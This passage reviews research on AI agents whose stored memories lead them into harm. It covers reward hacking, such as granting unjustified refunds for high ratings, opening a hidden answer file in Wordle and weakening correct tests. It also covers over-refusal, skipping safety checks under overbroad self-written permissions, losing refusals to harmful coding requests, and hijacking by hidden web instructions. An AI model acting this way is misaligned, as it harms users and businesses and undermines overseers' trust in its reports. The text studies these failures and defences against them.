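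The researchers count the whole gap between results on visible and hidden tests as reward hacking. But an honest programmer who can't get the features to work together would produce the same gap, so part of stronger models' advantage probably comes from ordinary programming skill.

### What a lasting memory adds

In the essay and checklist studies, whatever the model learned disappeared at the end of the conversation. A simple calculation shows how much a memory could change this. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of discovering a shortcut on each task, which was GPT-4o-mini's rate per sequence on the checklist. Without memory, it will use the shortcut on about 2 of 100 tasks. If it stores the shortcut when it first finds it and uses it on every task from then on, the expected number is

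$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.98^{\,t}\right)\approx 57$$

This is an upper estimate because it assumes that retrieval always finds the note, the note works on every task, and nobody deletes it. The formula also gives an average over many agents, which rises smoothly. A single agent would behave normally until it found the shortcut, then change all at once.

Wahi makes the same point about any text that a system keeps and reuses. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt can spoil a whole class of later answers, rather than the single answer that a misleading explanation in one conversation may spoil. People can read such text, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since one added line can change behaviour far more than a long addition.

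Wahi also summarises a case from a production system, in which software revised a model's instructions to raise the scores a judge gave the model's reasons for its findings. One revision raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of the model's reported defects that were real (its precision) did not change.

This is a clear example of a misleading score, and the trick was in stored text that would have applied to all later inputs. But Wahi's short summary is a second-hand account of an earlier report by the same author and doesn't name the product. The text was a set of instructions that an optimisation program revised, rather than lessons an agent wrote after its own tasks.

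### Models that copy what earned good ratings

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of stored ratings more directly. They wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a new request and a history of past actions with the feedback they had earned. They put the history into the model's context in the format used by AgentNet, a system that stores successful and failed trajectories and retrieves the relevant ones.

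They ran the cases on seven models, three times each, and both a language model and a person judged the responses. A response counted as unsafe if it followed what had worked before at the expense of the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave unsafe responses in more than 60% of cases, with an average of 71.8%. Without the stored history, no model gave an unsafe response. GPT-5 consistently had the lowest rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible despite being one of the strongest models tested, so general capability evidently doesn't predict susceptibility well here either.

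The contrast with zero is good evidence that the stored histories caused the behaviour. It doesn't show how often an agent's own memory would cause it, because people wrote these histories for the experiment. An agent that had handled a normal mix of requests would have a more varied record. Shao and colleagues report similar results with memories from simulated conversations, but they use the hand-written cases as their main evidence because those allowed more control.

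It is also unclear how much the ratings mattered. A language model that sees several similar requests answered in the same way will often answer the next one that way, whether or not the earlier answers were rated highly. Testing the agent on the same histories with the ratings removed or reversed would help show whether it was imitating earlier answers or pursuing a good score.

Shao and colleagues call the behaviour "deployment-time reward hacking", a term that fits some of the cases better than others. Reward hacking requires a proxy reward that goes up, but the hand-written cases ended with the model's response, which nobody rated. In one of them, the model suggested a breathing exercise to someone with a gunshot wound. It was repeating an action that had earned good ratings before, but someone with a gunshot wound would be unlikely to rate it highly.

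### How one refund changed an agent's behaviour

The refund case comes from one of the simulated conversations, in which ratings did follow the agent's actions. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled customer service for 100 rounds, saving its experiences as it went. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests and recorded how many responses were unsafe. From their account, the sequence was:

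1. For the first 50 rounds, the agent's behaviour on the test requests stayed stable.
2. Between rounds 50 and 60, a customer made an unreasonable request for a refund, and the agent granted it.
3. The customer gave a high rating.
4. The software saved the exchange in memory along with the rating.
5. At round 60, the share of unsafe responses on the test requests jumped.

Shao and colleagues conclude from the logs that the agent had adopted a rule of thumb linking refunds with high ratings. The agent may never have written such a rule, because AgentNet's memory stores past cases, not general advice. The "rule" is the researchers' description of how the agent behaved with those cases in its context. Evidently, an agent can acquire a bad policy without storing a statement of it that a reviewer would recognise.

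The process could also sustain itself. Each new refund is likely to earn another high rating, and the software then saves it as another success for the agent to consult. After a few rounds, most of the relevant precedents may be refunds, even though only the first was an accident.

This fits the side-effect meaning of reward hacking. The customers were presumably more satisfied, as their ratings indicated, but the agent's behavior harmed the company, whose interests the ratings didn't measure.

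The evidence that the refund exchange caused the unsafe responses is limited. It comes from one run with one model and only ten test requests, so three changed responses move the unsafe rate by 30 points. The agent also saved other exchanges between rounds 50 and 60, any of which might have contributed. A direct test would be to delete the refund exchange from memory and repeat the test from round 60 to see whether the unsafe responses disappear.

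### Bad feedback and bad lessons

An agent can go wrong because the feedback was bad, or because it drew a bad lesson from good feedback. These failures can look alike but need different fixes.

The feedback in the checklist task was bad because the evaluator penalized honesty. A model that concluded "report that everything is complete" had understood the evaluator correctly. The lesson to copy expected dates from the test file is also an accurate description of what makes the test pass. Making such an agent learn more carefully would only help it find the exploit sooner.

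Wahi reports another production incident of this kind, in which corrupted labels led the optimisation software to remove correct compliance rules. The software was learning from wrong answers, not cheating to gain something. Inflated self-grades are bad feedback in the same way.

In the gunshot case, the earlier high ratings may have been deserved. If those patients were anxious but unhurt, reassurance was the right treatment, and a better evaluator would have given the same ratings. The mistake was then to apply the advice to someone with a different problem. Hippo's early lesson to answer "N/A" had the same fault. Stating when the advice applies would fix both.

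The refund case involves both faults. The rating left out the cost to the company, and a single unreasonable request was poor evidence about how to treat other customers. Correcting only the second fault wouldn't have been enough, because if unneeded refunds keep earning high ratings, an agent that waits for ten examples before drawing a conclusion will still draw the wrong one.

Someone can tell the two faults apart by judging the stored attempts again with better evidence than the original evaluator had. If the attempts were bad, the feedback needs repair. If they were good but the advice drawn from them fails on new tasks, the lesson needs repair. In the date example, comparing the script's output with the original orders would show that the passing script was wrong.

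### Evidence from newer models

The studies from 2024 and 2025 leave doubts because people wrote many of the memories, some of the tasks could be won only by cheating, and the models are now old. Research from 2026 reduces some of these doubts, but no single experiment described here removes all three.

*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six small Qwen models on the reward-hacking cases from Shao and colleagues. Before any further training, the models resisted the misleading memories in 54% to 73% of cases, more often than the leading models had in 2025. Small models may make less use of their context, but differences in prompting or judging could also explain the gap.

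Shi and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens after models train themselves on tasks they generated. Resistance fell from 61.0% to 34.1% in Qwen3-8B but rose slightly, from 53.7% to 58.5%, in the smallest coding model. Self-training changes the weights, so memory alone doesn't explain these shifts, and the memories in the test were still the hand-written ones.

Other researchers have built broader tests of how memory changes behaviour. *TAME* (2026) follows agents as they build up memory from harmless tasks, and reports that their ability may improve while their trustworthiness declines or fluctuates, depending on the field. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) follows the method of Shao and colleagues, comparing the share of all responses that are unsafe in models with and without a memory of highly rated experiences. That share alone doesn't show whether an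 agent is chasing ratings or has become less careful in general.

Agents also cheat when it isn't the only way to win. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that they are free to ignore. Across models, tasks and prompts, judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate was 82.5% on the task where some of the same people or things appeared in both the training and test data.

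The cheating rate was only 16.3% on a task whose data contained nothing to learn. Agents often read the test answers on that task too, but the judges were told to count this only if the final solution used them. The overall rate therefore depends on which tasks are chosen and what the judges count as cheating. The agents in these tests also had no memory of earlier tasks, so the results show that current agents take optional shortcuts but don't show that stored lessons teach them to.

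Roth and colleagues come closest to testing what accumulated experience adds in recent models. They had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row with the whole history in context. A hidden file contained the solution to each game, and the software recorded whether the agent opened it, although Wordle can be won honestly. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before they first used the file. After that, they almost always used it again. A Qwen model and a Kimi model never opened the file in this experiment.

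The cheating that Roth and colleagues describe as "addictive" has a plainer explanation. An agent that has found the file knows where to look in the next game, so cheating again is much easier. Part of the pattern may also come from comparing different runs. If some runs are more prone to cheating from the start, they will contain both the first cheats and most of the later ones, even if the first cheats didn't cause the later ones.

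The instructions didn't forbid reading other files either, so an agent might have thought it was allowed to use the file. But the researchers quote reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules of the game before breaking them. In a separate experiment that explicitly banned cheating, the models cheated less but did not stop.

These agents had a complete record of their earlier games, but an agent with a memory of lessons would have only what it had chosen to write down. Researchers could adapt the Wordle experiment to test such an agent. After each game, the agent would write a lesson, and the software would clear everything else from its context. The researchers could then check whether any lesson mentioned the hidden file, and whether an agent with that lesson opened the file sooner than an agent without it.

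## How harmless experience can make an agent less safe

Safe behaviour sometimes means not acting. An agent should refuse a harmful request, and it should stop and ask before doing something it can't undo. But a memory built from completed tasks consists mostly of actions that worked and advice on how to finish tasks, with very little about refusing or stopping. An agent that reads this memory before a harmful task may go ahead where it would otherwise have refused. This can happen even if every stored task was harmless, every verdict on it was correct, and the agent has no score to gain.

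### Attack success rates before and after practice

Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in seven models. For the web tests, an agent first used Agent Workflow Memory to build a memory from 812 ordinary WebArena tasks. The memory then stayed fixed while the agent was tested on the 100 harmful tasks in BrowserART and 657 web-based cases from Agent-SafetyBench, which cover dangers such as leaking private data. For the household tests, the agent practised on 269 harmless chores in a simulated home and then received 269 hazardous instructions, all from SafeAgentBench.

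The table shows the attack success rate before and after practice. This rate is the share of harmful or risky cases in which the agent behaved unsafely.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
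| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, 2 to 7 on Agent-SafetyBench and 3 to 12 in the home. The paper reports these increases relative to the starting rate, so GPT-4o's 13-point increase on BrowserART appears as 35.1%. Claude's increase on BrowserART was only six tasks out of 100, which would prove little alone, but the evidence is strong because the rate rose in every comparison.

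Agents that kept learning with ReasoningBank became less safe early on and did not recover. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe behavior on Agent-SafetyBench rose slowly, from about 52% to just over 55% over more than 800 learning steps.

### Why the agents went ahead

Zhao and colleagues hired three people to examine cases in which an agent behaved safely without lessons and unsafely with them. In one case, the agent was told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It had retrieved three lessons from harmless chores: activate key components such as lighting, locate objects before moving them, and break a task into smaller steps. It explained how each lesson applied, then planned to light the candle and shut it in the cabinet. Another agent, told to break a window, cited a lesson that tasks can be completed by following a sequence of steps.

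These lessons contain almost no information, and none of them recommends anything dangerous. They may make the agent less safe simply by filling its context with talk of getting things done. The agent's standing instructions already encouraged it to proceed when an item was missing, with the line "you can still give it a try".

The annotators chose one main cause for each case. Sometimes the lesson described an action that was safe in its original setting but not in the new one, and sometimes it was general advice on carrying out tasks. These two causes together accounted for at least 82% of the BrowserART cases for every model.

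In the remaining cases, the lesson had only helped the agent produce its plan in the right format. The agent had already tried to follow the harmful instruction and failed, and practice made it competent enough to succeed. These cases were rare on BrowserART but made up 18% to 39% of the cases in the home, with the highest share for Claude. A rising attack success rate can therefore reflect growing skill as well as declining caution.

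The percentages also show that there were few cases. Claude's figures on BrowserART are consistent with a total of 11, but the number of tasks on which attacks succeeded rose by only five in that experiment. If the annotators saw every case, about six other tasks must have changed from unsafe to safe.

### Testing whether the notes themselves are responsible

Agents that retrieved more lessons were less safe. With Qwen3-14B in the household tests, retrieving seven or nine lessons led to more unsafe behaviour than retrieving one or three, and GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on the web. More lessons also make a longer input, which is where the control with longer instructions in place of notes helps. Averaged over its five models, the attack success rates were:

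| Benchmark | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Length accounts for about 1 of the 12 points on BrowserART and for none of the increase in the home. But the longer instructions mostly elaborated on rules the agent already had, so the control doesn't show whether the harm comes specifically from advice about completing tasks or would come from any text labelled as past experience. Testing the agent with notes on an unrelated subject would help separate the two.

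The researchers also estimated how much each part of the input contributed to Qwen3-32B's output. The notes' contribution stayed high through the model's layers, while that of the extra instructions faded. This confirms that the model was using the notes, but the estimates can't show whether the notes pushed it towards harm.

### Remembering refusals

An agent in ordinary use will also receive some harmful requests, and it may store how it responded to them. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience in three versions. The agent had carried out every task in the first, refused every task in the second, and carried out some and refused others in the third.

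With GPT-4o on web tasks, records of carrying out harmful requests made the agent steadily less safe. Records of refusals, alone or in the mixture, largely prevented this, but the agent then succeeded less often on harmless tasks because it had begun to refuse some of them, which researchers call *over-refusal*. Three other models tested in the simulated home showed the same trade-off, with the mixture falling between the two extremes.

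A lesson drawn from a refusal can generalise as badly as one drawn from a success. After refusing to put a lit candle in a cabinet, an agent might store "do not light candles indoors" and then refuse to light one on a dinner table. The researchers chose which kind of record each agent stored, so the experiment doesn't show what mixture would build up naturally. An agent that already carries out many harmful requests would presumably store many records of doing so, while one that refuses them would store refusals, so the initial difference between them could grow.

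Notes about caution can also protect an agent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes agents that spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite their own core instruction file. The researchers gave one agent's revised file to four models and tested them on 30 web pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 with Qwen3-32B, from 7 to 4 with DeepSeek-V3.2, and by one with each of the other two models.

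The likely reason is that the agents had been reading about safety, which about a third of the most popular posts on Moltbook discussed. The test was small and covered only one file, and resisting hidden instructions is different from refusing a user. Still, the result counts against the idea that self-modification always makes agents less safe.

### A coding agent that stopped refusing

Shao and colleagues report the largest loss of refusals. They used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past attempts, with Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model. The agent worked on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified for three rounds. They then placed its strategies in the model's context and asked the model to write harmful programs.

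Before the practice, the agent refused 99.4% of the harmful requests and complied successfully with 0.6%. Afterwards it refused 54.4% and complied successfully with 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases. The 45-point fall in refusals therefore overstates the immediate harm, although a more capable model might have succeeded in some of those cases.

This is a much bigger change than most in the web and household tests. The practice and the harmful requests both involved writing code, so the agent may have treated the strategies as more relevant. But Shao and colleagues tested only one model this way and didn't control for the length of the added text. The result shows that a nearly perfect refusal rate can fall sharply without any change to the weights, but not how often this happens. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references recovered only part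 of the loss.

### Unsafe tools that agents make and reuse

A tool written for a harmless job can also become dangerous when an agent reuses it elsewhere. Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of similar tasks, each pair designed around a different kind of security weakness. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. In the second, a weakness in that tool, or careless use of it, could do harm.

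Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely on the second task in an average of 65.5% of cases, from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. In slightly more than half of these failures, the tool was flawed. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool without a check that the new situation required. In a separate demonstration, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

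Such a mistake doesn't require any eagerness to act. The agent treats a tool that worked once as suitable for every similar job.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeated this kind of test with 11 newer models, again with 25 cases. The rate of unsafe reuse ranged from 24% with GPT-5.2 to 56% with Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged 43%. The reported rate before the agents could build up tools was zero, but that comparison means little because the measure counts only failures that involve a stored tool, so an agent without one can't fail on it. Neither test shows whether an agent that wrote new code for the second task would have been safer.

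### Private details in a growing memory

The longer an agent works, the more information it stores that it could later reveal in the wrong context. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant at a medical practice that keeps notes on one diabetic patient and later copies her details into a reply to another.

It is hard to show that memory causes such leaks. An agent with memory worked through 1,867 emails from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, and its violations mounted. But violations also mounted for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

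Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved copies of the memory at different stages and tested the agent with each copy on the same messages. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent replied safely without it and the unsafe content could have come from a retrieved entry. These violations became more common as the memory grew. The order of the earlier tasks mattered much less than the amount of material. The pattern held across the memory designs they tested for office assistants, and for agents like OpenClaw, which keep their notes in plain files.

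Many of the test messages had already caused a violation in a pilot run, so the rates are higher than an ordinary user would see. Randomly chosen messages showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also leaves out cases where memory made a reply safer.

### Memories written to mislead

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the best-known benchmark for unsafe memories, starts with a memory store that already contains bad advice. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a mixture of correct and misleading entries for 108 questions about subjects such as health, finance and privacy. The misleading entries are mostly accurate but leave out a warning, or record only the occasions when taking a risk turned out well. People checked them before use. Each case has three rounds of related questions, and the software saves the agent's answer to memory after each round.

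The researchers tested nine models, and asked three of them the same questions without memory. They also gave the agents a correction tool, which lets an agent rewrite a misleading entry before it answers. These are the attack success rates in the first round:

| Model | No memory | Misleading memory | Misleading memory and correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
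| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | 19.0% |

Misleading entries added 35 to 42 points, and the tool removed much of the damage. But agents with the tool could also search the web and had instructions to question what they retrieved. Those instructions alone brought Gemini down to 46%. With all three, Gemini did better than it had without any memory, so part of the improvement must come from something other than repairing the entries.

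The problem got worse in runs where a simulated user praised shortcuts and criticised caution. By the third round, this feedback had raised GPT-5's rate from 59% to 78%, and from 22% to 46% when it had the correction tool.

MemEvoBench also has 83 cases in which the agent carries out a procedure, such as sharing a document, with records of earlier procedures in its memory. Memory made almost no difference in these cases. In the first round, the two models tested both with and without it failed in 77% to 78% of cases either way. The failures evidently came mainly from the tasks or the models themselves, which doesn't support Xie and colleagues' general conclusion that memory is the source of the risk. The correction tool also helped less on these tasks, where agents had no web search. It lowered Gemini's failure rate from 75% to 54% but left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 64%.

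*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports even larger effects from its 40 designed histories of highly rated actions. Ten of its 11 models behaved unsafely in 10% to 20% of cases without the histories and in 63% to 80% with them. GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to 63%. The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe response with or without the histories.

The rate rose most in the customer-service cases, reaching at least 90% for all ten susceptible models. Some of that rise may come from models trying to earn good ratings, as in the refund case. Claude's rate was zero in these cases, but the same model became less safe in all three tests by Zhao and colleagues.

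### Overbroad permissions in models from 2026

The strongest evidence for newer models comes from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). Agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to keep asking, and the agent finished the job and wrote a note. A new session then started with that note in the context. The new task had high stakes, such as changing where a company's payments go, and it contained a problem that the agent could have found by looking or asking.

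Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. Coding chores increased unsafe behavior by nearly the same amount on everyday tasks as on coding tasks. The user had only asked for fewer questions, but agents also skipped safety checks that they could have run without disturbing anyone.

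Liang and colleagues separate errors in writing a note from errors in applying it. Let $S(H)$ be the situations in which the original exchange $H$ justifies an action, and $S(m)$ the situations that the wording of the memory $m$ covers. The note is too broad if

$$S(m)\setminus S(H)\neq\varnothing$$

meaning that it covers at least one situation in which the action isn't justified. A note such as "do not ask before deleting files" is too broad if the user meant one to-do file. An agent can also write an accurate note and later apply it where it doesn't belong.

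A raw transcript can't give wider permission than the user did, because it is the original exchange. Agents given transcripts instead of notes still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases, so much of the error comes from how agents apply the memory. Writing notes usually made the error worse. In a model-based rating of 599 notes, 93% gave wider permission than the user had. But how broad a note looked did not reliably predict how much harm it caused, so a reviewer can learn only a limited amount from reading it.

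The same happened with other kinds of notes. After users complained that nobody had caught their mistakes, Opus 4.7 wrote notes about being rigorous. It then claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, which resembles over-refusal. In another experiment, agents that had updated outdated tests later weakened correct tests that had caught a fault in a security check. With notes from updating outdated tests, Opus 4.8's cheating rate on a benchmark with impossible tests rose from 29% to 74%, while Claude Fable 5's rate barely changed.

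The set-up favours large effects because the scripted users explicitly encouraged the behaviour that later caused harm, and the software always loaded the note. An agent with hundreds of notes might never retrieve it. Most of the tests used Claude models. Above all, the researchers tested whether agents stopped to check, not whether they refused harmful requests. The results show that the newest models still apply harmless experience too widely, but they don't show whether ordinary successful work weakens those models' refusals as much as it did in the older models.

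### How realistic memories change the size of the effect

The studies with the most artificial memories generally report the largest effects:

| Study | Origin of the memories | Increase in unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The agents' own notes from ordinary tasks | 2 to 14 points |
| Shao and colleagues, coding agent | The agent's own strategies from software problems | 20 points |
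| Liang and colleagues, permissions | The agents' own notes from scripted sessions | About 35 to 80 points |
| Xie and colleagues, first-round questions | Entries that another model wrote to mislead | 35 to 42 points |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Histories that researchers designed | None for one model, 50 to 65 points for ten |

The models and tests also differ, so origin can't explain the whole pattern. For an agent that learns from ordinary work, the best estimate is an increase of between a few points and about 20 points. The larger figures show what can happen when a particularly bad note reaches the context.

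Small increases depend more on accurate judging. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge responses, including those of agents built on GPT-4o, though they report that its ratings correlate strongly with human ratings. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on about 91% of 855 examples. A judge that is wrong in 9% of cases could create a difference of 2 points if it is stricter or more lenient towards answers that draw on memory.

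For the OpenClaw-type agents, Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique fake credentials in the files and searched everything the agent wrote for those credentials. This check doesn't use a model judge, so judging mistakes can't explain why leaks still became more common as harmless memory accumulated.

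## Choosing what to save, reviewing it and undoing it

A reviewer who only reads an agent's notes will overlook many of the harmful ones. Lessons such as "break a task into smaller steps" look innocent, and the agent that began handing out refunds may never have written a rule about them. Builders therefore need other safeguards. Researchers have tested most of the following steps, usually one or two at a time:

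| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where an entry came from | Unsupported entries, and later entries built on a bad one | Bad entries with a complete record | Logging everything the model read |
| Check it before saving | Broken code and unsupported claims | Mistakes that the checker shares | Extra runs, or a person's time |
| Limit where it applies | Sound advice used on the wrong task | Advice that is wrong everywhere | Tasks where the advice would have helped |
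| Test the changed memory on earlier tasks | Lost abilities | Anything the tests don't measure | Repeated runs of every test |
| Watch behaviour over time | Slow decline and changes in the outside world | Harm done between checks | Regular tests and someone to act on them |
| Restore an earlier version | Damage discovered late | Actions the agent has already taken | Good entries added since |

### Recording where an entry came from

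For each entry, the software should store the trajectory it came from, the evaluator's verdict, the date and the model that wrote it. It should also store which older entries were in the model's context at the time, because any of them could have influenced the new one.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares two ways of listing these "parents": listing everything the model saw while writing the new entry, or only the three items closest to it in meaning. The short list is easier to read but may leave out an item that supplied a detail in the entry. The full list avoids this problem, and the software can compile it from the prompt alone, but it has to do so when the entry is written. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that systems that condense their memories into summaries have often destroyed the links that a later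 deletion would need to follow.

A log of what the agent loaded during each task also helps explain failures. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) presents Recuris, a system that revises an agent's skills and the rules for loading them. Yu, Wu and colleagues planted a fault in one of three parts of a working system (the skills, the record of progress on the task, or the loading rules) and asked a model to find it. The model was right 13% of the time when it saw only the outcome, 37% with the ordinary transcript and 65% with a log of what the system had loaded and why. Always naming the same part would score 33%. The model never identified a fault in the loading rules from the transcript, because a skill that fails to load leaves no trace in the transcript.

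None of this shows that an entry is correct. A refund lesson could have a perfect record of its origin, tracing it to a real customer and a real five-star rating, and still be wrong.

### Checking an entry before saving it

*Memento-Skills* describes an automatic check for revised skills. After a failed task, a model reads the trajectory and picks the skill most responsible for the failure. A second step rewrites that skill. The system then generates a test case, runs the new version on it and has a judge score the result. If the new version fails, the system goes back to the old one.

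The full system scored 66.0% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools. A version with no skill revision at all scored 52.3%, so the difference doesn't show how much the check alone contributed.

Like other self-written tests, the check can repeat the model's misreading of the task, so a faulty skill may pass. Many wrong programs passed when Reflexion tested its own work on MBPP. The expected answer should come from another source, such as the original records or a test written by a person. Jun Wang, a co-author of *Memento-Skills*, told VentureBeat that reliable self-improvement needs a well-designed system for judging performance.

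Written advice is harder to check than code. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent evaluates its skills before reusing them, with unit tests (small automatic tests of a piece of code) counted as the strongest evidence. For text-only skills, its evaluator has to rely on trial runs in an isolated environment, comparison with the original trajectory, and feedback from later use. For new tools, Shao and colleagues propose, but did not test, an automatic scan for security flaws, followed by a fresh safety check whenever the agent reuses the tool in a new setting.

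A library can accept a new entry provisionally. *SkillForge* (2026) adds a rewritten skill on "trial" status and keeps the previous version in place. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that bars an agent from changing a skill during a session in which it has loaded that skill. A person must approve any edit, and the edited skill must pass verification again before the next session. The system also logs every attempted edit, including refused ones, with a digital fingerprint of the skill before and after.

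If an agent writes 30 entries a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, the work takes an hour a day, and the reviewer will probably start approving entries without reading them. It seems more sensible to require approval only for entries that affect money, deletion, private data or permissions. People also need to be able to find the entries, which is fairly easy with a plain file such as Claude Code's MEMORY.md.

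### Limiting where an entry applies

A correct entry can still do harm if the agent sees it at the wrong time. Yu and colleagues tested this on 114 simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, such as returning one item and exchanging another. An agent with a verified list of unfinished goals but no skills completed 82.0% of the tasks. An agent with ten skills in its context on every turn completed only 65.6%. When the software supplied just the skill for the action the agent was about to take, the agent completed 83.6%.

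The last two agents had the same skills, so the 18-point gap between them came from how the skills were loaded. In this experiment, careful loading kept the skills from doing harm, but the agent that used it scored only 1.6 points higher than the one without skills, which is within the margin of error.

The builder can enforce such a limit in software, so that a lesson about British files loads only for files from the British office. A cheaper method is to tell the agent how much weight to give its memories. Shao and colleagues instructed agents to treat retrieved memories as references, not rules, and to decide independently on the basis of the current situation:

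| Measure | No memory | Memory | Memory with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe choices after highly rated histories | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The instruction undid 28% of the damage on the first and third measures and 38% on the second. That is a good result for a sentence or two of text, but the agent still makes unsafe choices in half of such cases, which is far from safe. The instruction also applies to the agent's good lessons, so a builder who adds it should check that the agent still follows them.

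### Testing the changed memory on earlier tasks

To find out whether a new skill interferes with the rest of the memory, the builder needs a *regression test*, which repeats tasks the agent could already do. Checking the new skill alone can't show this.

Recuris tests each proposed change to its memory before accepting it. On the shop benchmark, Yu and colleagues split the tasks into 16 for learning, 12 for deciding whether to accept a change, and 86 for the final evaluation. A model studies logs of failed attempts and proposes a patch to the memory. The software then runs the failed task and the 12 decision tasks with both the old and new memory. It accepts the patch only if the patch fixes the failure and doesn't lower the other results by more than a preset amount.

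The agent solved 54.1% of the 86 final tasks with the starting memory, which had no skills, and between 63.1% and 71.5% with the revised memories whose skills reached it. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the evidence for the acceptance test is weaker. After accepted patches, the agent became less reliable on 4 of the 42 decision tasks (9.5%) that it had previously solved on every attempt. The figure was 25.9% when the researchers reran an unchanged memory, and about the same after rejected patches. But Recuris had accepted patches partly because they did well on these same tasks, so selection explains part of the difference.

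The figure of 25.9% also shows how noisy such tests are. Suppose an agent had solved all 12 decision tasks reliably, and each had an independent 25.9% chance of looking worse on a rerun. The chance that none of them would look worse is

$$(1-0.259)^{12}\approx 0.03$$

so a rule that rejected a patch after any new failure would throw out about 97% of harmless patches. A workable rule has to allow for some random failures, which means that it will also let some real damage through.

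Recuris rejected three patches that turned out to improve results on the 86 final tasks. In a further run, Yu and colleagues recorded the verdict from the decision tasks but did not enforce it. Enforcing it would have blocked two of the three patches, yet all three resulting memories scored 14 to 18 points higher than the starting one. Using more decision tasks would reduce such mistakes, but each proposed change would need more test runs.

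Every test in this experiment measured whether the agent completed the customer's request, and adding more tests of that kind won't detect the problems described in the previous two sections. The test set must also include harmful requests the agent should refuse, actions it should ask about first, and cases where the easiest way to get a good score is the wrong way to do the task.

### Watching behaviour over time

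Some harm appears only after the agent has saved many entries or when its work changes, so the builder has to repeat the tests at intervals. With a test every ten rounds, as in the refund case, an agent could misbehave for up to ten rounds before anyone noticed.

Counting how often the agent uses its entries is also useful. One version of Recuris's memory brought almost no improvement on the 86 tasks. The log showed that its skills had not loaded on any of them, because of a fault in the loading rules. Someone who saw only the score might have deleted skills that worked.

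ANCHOR, from Shi and colleagues, adds a separate language model to supervise the agent's learning. The supervisor reads samples of the agent's tasks, plans, reasoning and answers, along with the test results. It describes problems, such as a security risk or an unnecessary step, but doesn't provide solutions. The software summarises the supervisor's comments and adds them to the agent's instructions for the next round.

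They tested this on systems that create their own practice tasks and retrain their weights on the results. The table shows how often the models resisted misleading memories in the hand-written reward-hacking cases. In the fixed safety prompt control, the models received standing rules but no feedback.

| Model | Before self-training | After self-training | With a fixed safety prompt | With ANCHOR |
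|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
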